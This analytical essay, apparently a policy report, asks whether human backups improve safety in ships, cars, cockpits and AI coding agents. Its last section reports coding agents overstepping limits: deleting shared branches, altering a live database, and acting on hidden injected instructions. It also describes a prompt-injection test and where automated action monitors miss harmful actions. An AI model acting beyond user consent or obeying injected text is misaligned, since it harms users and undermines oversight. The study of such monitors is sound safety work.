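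The convention dates from 1982, when its drafters could assume that a merchant ship had people on board. The legal reason rests partly on precedent, though it still binds IMO. A named master also gives courts and insurers someone to hold responsible. At the May 2026 session, one state raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, which would make owners pay for damage even if nobody proved fault. That would make it less important to have a master to blame, but it wouldn't weaken the case for having one to make decisions.

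### Why the master must sometimes be on board

The code allows the master to work from shore only when no one is aboard the ship. If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be there too. IMO reviewed this provision while finishing the code and reaffirmed it, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* (2026).

The safety reason is more direct here. People who have to fight a fire or abandon ship need a leader who can see what is happening, and the link to shore may fail in the same accident. The Nautical Institute's *MASS*, an article from a professional body for mariners, argues for adequate crewing as a precaution, even during experiments. The institute's members have careers at stake, but a crew facing a fire would also have good reason to support this position.

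Still, the rule goes further than this argument. It treats a technician aboard for an afternoon in port the same as a crew of ten in mid-ocean. A rule based purely on safety would depend on how many people were on board, for how long and how far from help. It might also accept someone else trained in evacuation, much as a metro can use an attendant who isn't a driver. IMO's committee decided that, for now, the code didn't need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. The law of the sea doesn't settle the matter, since it requires a master but doesn't specify where the master must be. This part of the rule looks like a sound precaution that precedent has made too broad.

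A rescue shows the problem. If a ship with no one on board picks up survivors from a lifeboat, it then has people on board, but its master is ashore and can't join them. Under the code's chapter on rescue, survivors should be able to communicate with a remote operations centre, so the master is evidently expected to stay there. IMO could fix this by limiting the provision to people who board in the ordinary course of a voyage.

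Under the provision, owners cannot take the master off a ship while other crew remain on board. A ship that needs one deckhand to handle the mooring lines must also carry its master, unless the master handles the lines. Robotic mooring could therefore remove two people instead of one.

### Ships promised without crews

The best-known test is *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship that the fertiliser company Yara and the technology company Kongsberg began developing in 2017. They originally planned to sail it with a crew in 2018 and autonomously by 2020, according to Maritime Business World's *Yara Birkeland project paused due to coronavirus* (2020). The companies later moved these dates to 2020 and 2022, and then the pandemic paused the project. gCaptain's *Yara Birkeland World’s First Autonomous Zero Emission Ship* reports that this delayed delivery by more than a year.

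In 2017, the Yara Birkeland was expected to operate without a crew in three years. In August 2021, Old Salt Blog reported that the ship would make its first voyage, without a crew, by the end of the year. It made the voyage, from Horten to Oslo, with a crew, and autonomous operation was then expected to take at least two more years. Nearly 18 months after the ship entered service, Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* ("Yara Birkeland still sails with a crew") reported that the project's leader hoped to make it autonomous within another two years. The pandemic explains only part of the delay.

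But the crew has shrunk. Baird Maritime's *Semi-autonomous navigation* reports that the ship started with a full crew and a plan to transfer control to shore in stages. By July 2024 it could leave its quay, sail to the port of Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator watched. The crew still moored it by hand, and Yara was about to move the electrician ashore, which would leave two people on board. Kongsberg's *First electric autonomous ship* describes a "minimal crew" on board and a captain in the control centre.

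The MASS Code probably did not cause the delay. The original deadlines passed years before IMO adopted it, and the ship's route is entirely within Norway, where the national maritime authority decides. The conditions are also about as easy as a cargo ship could have, since the main crossing is about seven nautical miles, close to the coast, in an area where a traffic service monitors shipping. If the ship still needs a crew there, crossing an ocean without one will be harder.

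SINTEF attributes the slow progress to immature technology, immature rules and a lack of precedent. *Marit*, another electric ship, is meant to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but carries two people while it waits for final approval. Developers want to move the navigator ashore next and the captain last. In another Norwegian test, a fish-farm support vessel sailed about 160 nautical miles autonomously, supervised from land. gCaptain's *Fish Farm Support Vessel Completes Complex Autonomous Voyage in Norway* reports that it carried a crew "for safety and regulatory reasons". These reasons are hard to separate, because a regulator who doubts the equipment will also require the crew.

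The competing interests of owners and crews seem to matter less in shipping than on the railways. Owners want smaller crews, but SINTEF cites a 2021 industry forecast that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. A shortage makes it harder to argue that remote operation will put officers out of work. Ordinary seafarers have less reason to be reassured, and the Cook Islands asked IMO how it would ensure a fair transition to other jobs for the many seafarers from developing countries.

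### The engine room that engineers could leave

Shipowners have already removed one watchkeeper successfully, the engineer on watch in the engine room at night. Engineers once stood watch beside the engines day and night. From the 1960s, shipowners began to leave engine rooms unattended for part of the day, and the practice is now routine on cargo ships. Engineers typically do maintenance during the day, check the machinery in the evening and go to bed, with one of them on call.

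SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, sets out what replaces the person on watch. Sensors detect fires, flooding and machinery faults. An alarm sounds in the control room and in the cabin of the engineer on duty, and the system alerts the bridge to anything that needs the deck officer's attention. If nobody responds within a set time, a general alarm calls the other engineers. When a fault creates immediate danger, the system automatically shuts down the affected machinery. It stops the main engine only to prevent serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion, because losing propulsion near rocks could be worse than a damaged engine.

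This removal lasted for several reasons. The engine room is an enclosed space whose designers know what is in it, and many faults first show up as a change in temperature, pressure or fluid level, which a sensor can measure. The ship can often drift safely for a few minutes. Most importantly, although nobody monitors the machinery constantly anymore, somebody who knows it is still on board as a backup, asleep a few decks above.

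SOLAS also requires a ship with an unattended engine room to be as safe as one with engineers on watch. This equivalence rule didn't stop owners from leaving engine rooms unattended, probably because they could make the change in small steps and send the engineers back whenever the equipment failed. DNV reports that IMO plans new standards by 2028 because alarms could still overwhelm engine control room staff in critical situations.

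The precedent gives only partial support to crewless ships, because an engineer ashore can read the same alarm but can't tighten a leaking joint. Norway's developers have reduced this problem by starting with short routes and with ships such as *Marit*, whose electric motors need less attention than a large diesel engine. On the bridge, a comparable step would let the officer leave during quiet periods and return when an alarm sounds. Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues (2026) have published early evidence on such "periodically unmanned bridges". A bridge is harder to leave unattended than an engine room, because the main dangers come from other ships, which the designer doesn't control.

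### Several ships and a lost link

MUNIN's designers imagined one operator watching about six ships. In the system SINTEF describes, the screens show only the most important information about each ship until one has a problem, then switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over some of them.

Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 5 percent of the time, at random times. With *n* ships, the probability that at least two need it at once is 1 − 0.95^*n* − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n*−1). For three ships this is 0.7 percent, or about ten minutes a day. For six it is 3.3 percent, or about 47 minutes. Doubling the fleet makes overlapping problems more than four times as common, so the need for standby crews grows faster than the fleet.

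The real risk could be higher, because problems don't arise independently. A storm can affect every ship in an area, and a power cut at the centre affects every ship it controls. A standby crew in the same building couldn't help during the power cut. The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator or master. It does say that dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship for the whole of an emergency, which implies that somebody else must look after the master's other ships. A separate problem is whether people can stay alert while watching screens on which little happens.

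If the link fails, even an attentive operator can do nothing. Under the code, communications should keep their full capacity after any single failure. If the connection still becomes too poor for safe operation, the ship should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested in advance. It might slow down, hold its position, anchor or head for open water. A metro train can usually stop and wait, but a ship without power drifts, and one that stops in a narrow channel blocks other traffic. The right response depends on where the ship is, so a single fallback may not be enough.

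While the link to shore is down, the master is still responsible for the ship but cannot intervene. The ship is then fully autonomous, even if it was certified as having human oversight. A regulator who approves an empty ship has to trust its software to act alone at least until the link returns, including during storms and fires that damage equipment on board, which are among the most likely times for trouble. Keeping people on the ship would remove this dependence, which is a good reason to do so on long ocean routes until the software has been shown to handle a lost link safely.

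The evidence from ships mainly supports the first explanation, that people on board do work that nothing yet replaces, especially mooring, repairs and emergency response. Rules explain part of the rest, but the requirement for a master comes from the law of the sea, not from a test of equivalent safety. There is little evidence of bias, although habit partly explains why the rule about the master's presence is so broad.

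Norway's maritime authority could publish a record of each time someone aboard *Yara Birkeland* or *Marit* did something the shore centre could not, along with a list of the equipment each ship still lacks for approval. Once the authority approved a crewless voyage, these records would help show whether the crew had stayed because the ship needed their work or only because the rules required them.

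## Whether a person kept as backup can do the job

Two people still ride on *Marit*, ready to step in if its automation fails. They make the ship safer only if they notice the failure in time and respond correctly. A backup who can't do this may even increase the danger if designers leave out other protection because somebody is on board.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, radar operators hunting submarines for the Royal Air Force missed more contacts the longer they watched the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour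 and 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by letting people rest every other half hour, or by telling them each time whether they had caught the signal.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults and found that, over time, they became more reluctant to report a signal, less able to tell signals from background, and more prone to complete lapses of attention. Training might correct the reluctance, but it is unlikely to prevent the lapses.

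People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Good automation fails far less often than that, so making it more reliable tends to make the person monitoring it worse at catching the failures that remain.

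These were dull tasks with nothing at stake, and researchers have had more trouble finding the decrement in real jobs, where people can move about, talk and vary what they do. But monitoring an automated car is more like watching Mackworth's clock than most jobs are. When Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton (2018) had drivers in a simulated automated car watch for hazards, detection fell steeply within 40 minutes.

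### Regaining understanding at takeover

An alarm can get the attention of someone monitoring a system, but that person still has to work out what is happening. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when nothing was wrong. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. A car that allows only the average time won't give many drivers enough time.

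Professional pilots can fail at this too. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and lost lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never clearly identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was experienced and awake, but he had missed the events that would have explained what he saw.

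### What a second checker adds

In theory, even a backup who is far from perfect can be very valuable. If one checker misses a fault with probability *p*₁, another misses it with probability *p*₂, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. Two such checkers who each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss only 1 percent.

Misses are often not independent. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a driver, and two pilots may trust the same faulty instrument. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, then

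P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each checker misses 10 percent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent, of all faults. The second checker then catches only 45 percent of the faults the first missed, instead of the 90 percent it would catch if their misses were independent.

| Each checker misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.25 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
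|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% |

Checkers may also be less careful when they share the job because they rely on each other. For example, a checker might miss 10 percent of faults alone but 20 percent when working with a colleague. If two such checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12 percent of faults, more than either would miss alone.

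A poor monitor can still be worth having. If automation misses one hazard in 100 and an inattentive person catches half of the missed ones, half as many get through. This holds only if nobody weakens the automation because the person is there.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path.

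About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the human operator time to take over. The car would then brake as hard as it could only if that could prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a reconstruction by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped short of a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

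That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

So the job was possible, but Uber had done little to make sure that anyone did it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Until about five months earlier, each car had also carried a second operator, who made notes while the first watched the road. Uber merged the two jobs after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Although the second operator was there to take notes, they could also have spotted the pedestrian or noticed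 the phone.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator. It also installed a camera that sent an alert when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in that seat to four hours a shift. But Uber also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and began phasing out the one-second delay. These two changes might have saved the woman even with the same distracted operator, so the second operator's return doesn't prove that the car needed one.

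Onboard operators sometimes prevented harm. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one, the operator took control to avoid a head-on collision, though the car still hit something else.

### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo opened a taxi service without onboard drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By August 2026 its driverless cars were in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo still uses onboard drivers when it enters a new place. In Germany, it plans to start by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

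Once self-driving cars no longer carry a driver, they can request help from remote staff, such as advice on getting around an obstruction. The staff answer, but the car still drives itself. This largely avoids the vigilance problem, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. A human driver would usually understand both situations, but a person kept as backup may not get the chance to help, because a car that has misread a closure may not request it.

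Many cars can also need help at once, as a fleet of ships can in a storm. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do that the answers came late, and some cars blocked streets.

Even so, the onboard driver has not returned. After a ban in California, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving across the country rather than putting drivers back in the cars, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. That is too few miles to compare deaths with any confidence, but the result is good evidence that the cars didn't need an onboard driver to match ordinary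 motorists on serious injuries.

Tesla kept its onboard monitors longer than it had planned. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides without monitors. Signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without them appeared only seven months later, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), which relayed tracking data given to The Verge. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described progress as slow.

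Tesla then expanded quickly. It said its cars had passed a million miles without onboard monitors by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It put dozens of cars with no steering wheel or brake pedal on Austin's streets the same day, according to *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026). Removing the controls makes it much harder to bring back an onboard backup operator. Fatal crashes are too rare for a million miles to show whether Tesla removed its monitors too soon.

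### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines have added, dropped and reconsidered a much simpler backup, a rule against leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and crashed the plane. Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. In practice, a flight attendant would step in while one pilot used the toilet.

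The following year the agency asked the industry whether this worked. Pilots sent 86 percent of the 3,784 responses, so EASA drew up a more balanced set of 268. Of these, 165 said the measure was not effective and appropriate, and 81 said it was, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). Among respondents who saw new risks, the most common complaint was that the measure harmed security. EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry. In July 2016 it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risk. RTÉ reported that EASA's spokesman described this assessment partly as "how well do you know your crew".

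German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in April 2017. Their association said the rule created other risks without increasing security, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four other cases of pilot suicide like the Germanwings crash, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017).

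This comparison is misleading. The cockpit door has to open anyway when a pilot leaves, so the comparison should include only the extra attacks that would succeed because an attendant also goes in and out. Most of those hijackings also happened before airlines fitted reinforced doors.

In February 2024, a Lufthansa captain left the cockpit of an Airbus A321 over Spain. Lufthansa no longer required an attendant to take the absent pilot's place. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot had a seizure, according to the Spanish investigators' *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024). He pressed a rudder pedal with a force about equal to the weight of a 50-kilogram person, close to what would have disconnected the autopilot. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it.

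Nobody outside the cockpit noticed in time to help. An air traffic controller called three times without an answer, then heard another Lufthansa aircraft on the next frequency and mistook it for the silent one. The captain learned that something was wrong only when he tried to get back into the cockpit. He used the emergency code, and the co-pilot eventually opened the door himself. The captain landed safely in Madrid.

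AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that the investigators concluded another person in the cockpit could have recognised the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, had earlier doubted that attendants could do even this, because many learn to open the door in a five-minute exercise and then forget how. This fault in the training is easy to fix.

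In May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) sets out the second person's duties, which include working the door, keeping distractions away from the pilot and knowing when to raise the alarm. The recommendation is still not mandatory, but an airline that wants to leave one pilot alone should now demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, whereas in 2016 it needed only its own risk assessment.

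The benefit is probably small. If airlines made 10 million flights a year, with one pilot alone for ten minutes on each, the highest published rate of sudden collapse would imply less than one collapse a year while a pilot was alone, and the autopilot would usually keep the aircraft safe. But the burden is small too, and the job suits a human backup because the watch lasts a few minutes, a seizure is hard to miss, and the right response is to open a door. The rule was originally meant to stop a pilot who is determined to crash, which is much harder.

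### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human backup can end up taking the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors. Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that 72 uneventful runs of the test route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so it was inconsistent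 to name her inattention as the probable cause.

This objection understates the operator's responsibility. Mackworth's participants lost concentration while trying to watch the clock, whereas she had chosen to watch something else. She would also have had time to act if she had been looking, so she did have some control. Still, Uber could have foreseen that some operators would do this, and could have caught it by checking its own recordings. The case also doesn't suggest that Uber kept people in its cars to take the blame, since it had recently halved the number of operators in each car.

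Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two faults. People generally can't do the oversight the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

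His examples come from government decisions about people, but Arizona's rules on self-driving cars had a similar weakness. Companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a statement that they met its requirements. Uber never sent one because companies with an operator on board didn't have to. The state also had no process for checking whether the operator was watching the road.

Even if Elish and Green are both right about this, there can still be a reason to keep a person. Someone has to be accountable, and the public has to consent to the system, and neither always depends on quick reactions. A ship's master can refuse to sail into a storm and explain the decision afterward. A passenger may reasonably want an employee to turn to, even one who could never stop the train in time. If people accept automation only on the condition that someone is present, removing that person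 breaks a promise to them.

But holding people responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to change what happened. Passengers' consent also means less if they wrongly believe that a human monitor can prevent crashes. And accountability doesn't require anyone in the vehicle. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which puts responsibility on the company that can fix the software.

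The evidence complicates the first explanation, since a person may stay because no equipment does the job yet and still be unable to do it reliably. The evidence supports that explanation best where the task is short and simple, as with the attendant in the cockpit, and least where one person must watch good automation for hours. Elish's argument adds a possible motive to the second explanation, because a company gains from having someone else to blame, but only internal records could show that any company kept a monitor for that reason.

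Transport operators could measure what their backups contribute by planting faults. Airports already test security screeners this way, adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners catch. A remote centre could insert simulated faults into its displays, and a robotaxi company could stage failures in a simulator or on a closed track, late in a shift as well as at the start. Recording separately what the automation and the person missed would give *p*₁, *p*₂ and the correlation between them. Safety would be a good reason to keep a backup who caught most of what the automation missed, but not one who caught very little.

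## AI agents: approval prompts, automated reviewers and the human fallback

In 2026 Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the actions that people were approving for its coding agent, Claude Code, and those people caught about one in seven. Anthropic published the result in August, as it was moving most of the approval work to software. It still brings a person back in some situations.

### How a coding agent acts

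A user describes a task to the agent, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language. The language model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs its next request, and this cycle can continue for hours.

Permission prompts interrupt this cycle before most actions that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". The main drawback of the prompts is that users can't start a large task and walk away.

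The caution was reasonable. Anthropic keeps a log of mistakes its agents make inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another tried to change a database in live use. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file can also redirect an agent.

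An approval prompt was also an easy safeguard to build. The designers didn't have to list every dangerous action in advance, because the user would judge each action as it came up.

### How users wore the prompts down

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they were careless, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

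Users did reject 39 percent of plans, the outlines an agent can present before it starts work. This suggests they read plans more closely than approval prompts. But a user may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show how many dangers they noticed.

The cautious default also led many users to bypass the prompts and let the agent work with almost no supervision. By June, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

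The person monitoring an AI agent was also the customer, and wanted to stop monitoring it. Unlike a train attendant, that person could end the job by changing a setting. Anthropic had reason to agree, because an agent that works for hours without interruption is a more useful product. Among its business customers, people who used automated review proposed about 25 percent more code changes, although the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

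### A classifier in place of the approver

Anthropic calls the replacement "auto mode". A second language model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read and search files without this review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can inspect and restore. Most other actions, such as running commands and contacting websites, go to the classifier.

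The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4 percent.

But the full system let through more dangerous actions than the first stage alone. Of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could range from under 10 percent to about 30 percent.

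The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification could lead it to the wrong decision. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it also received the agent's text and the results of the agent's actions. Withholding this material should also make the classifier less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

The classifier has to decide whether the user agreed to an action, which is harder than deciding whether the action is dangerous. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the branches on their own computer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant.

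### What people caught in the test

For Anthropic's main comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which they did in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

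| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0 percent. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

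This was mainly because the testers missed so many commands, and only slightly because they missed the same ones as the classifier. The correlation between their misses was about 0.09 by the formula for two checkers. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, instead of 6, and the combined total would still have been only 90.5 percent.

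Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The attention of people who watched Mackworth's clock declined in a similar way. But shorter sessions would not solve the problem, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and benefits from the result. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed files in somebody else's test environment. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of customers' records might be more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If the second is closer to the truth, companies could find the good reviewers and give them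 the job.

Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap. Developers four times as attentive as the testers would catch 54 percent of such commands, still far fewer than the classifier. If what they add to the classifier also grew fourfold, they would raise its catch rate by about two percentage points. That could justify human review of a dangerous action, but not of every routine command.

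Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

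Anthropic in effect set itself an equivalence test by asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does on French railways. In March, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". A regulator might have required a comparison with that careful user, but Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval. Auto mode was in preview in March and became the default on several plans in August. By late November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

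### Where the human comes back

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, Claude Code stops.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger the human fallback. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but they often won't be, because an agent may try several versions of the same idea. The fallback therefore mostly brings in a person when the classifier keeps blocking what the agent tries, which is a sensible time to ask one.

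The user is also more likely to notice danger in a blocked action than in a routine prompt, because people are much better at finding things that turn up often than things that are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous.

The user may have been away for hours and need to work out what the agent has been doing. Pilots and drivers face the same difficulty when they take over, but an agent, unlike an aircraft in a stall, can wait while the user reads.

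Still, after the third block the user gets a series of individual prompts, the form of oversight at which the testers did so badly. A better design might show the user one summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it, so that the user makes only one decision.

People also remain responsible for the most consequential changes. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from releasing software to production or merging code changes that no human has approved, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

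This partly restores the old design, because a person again approves individual actions. But the person now makes a few important decisions instead of hundreds of trivial ones, which should be an improvement. Plan approval may be a bigger improvement, because a user who reads a plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The decision is also about what the user wants, which is the hardest thing for the classifier to judge.

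None of this evidence shows that people catch dangers in plans or production changes. Anthropic's study tested people only on commands planted in routine prompts, where they were likely to do worst. Auto mode may also remove some useful contact with the user, because it encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. A short, well-timed question could supply the information about the user's consent that the classifier lacks.

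### How other coding agents involve people

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review, as well as a Full Access mode. Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test both companies' agents in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the material the agent read contained hidden instructions to do something harmful and irreversible.

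| | With automated review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The test is good evidence that the Claude models tested were harder to trick in these scenarios, but it doesn't show which company has the better reviewer. Codex's Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks by about 70 percent, while the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so Claude's reviewer had almost nothing to stop.

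All 720 attacks failed, but the true success rate may be above zero. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.4 percent. If ten runs of the same scenario provide little more information than one, the bound is closer to 4 percent. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, introduced in May 2025, worked in an isolated environment and submitted its finished changes for a person to review as a whole. The developer who had assigned the task could not give the required approval. This resembles the old practice of having colleagues check each other's code. It suits code changes better than actions with immediate effects outside the isolated environment.

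### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's published text of the rule on human oversight, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures should be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to:

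- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

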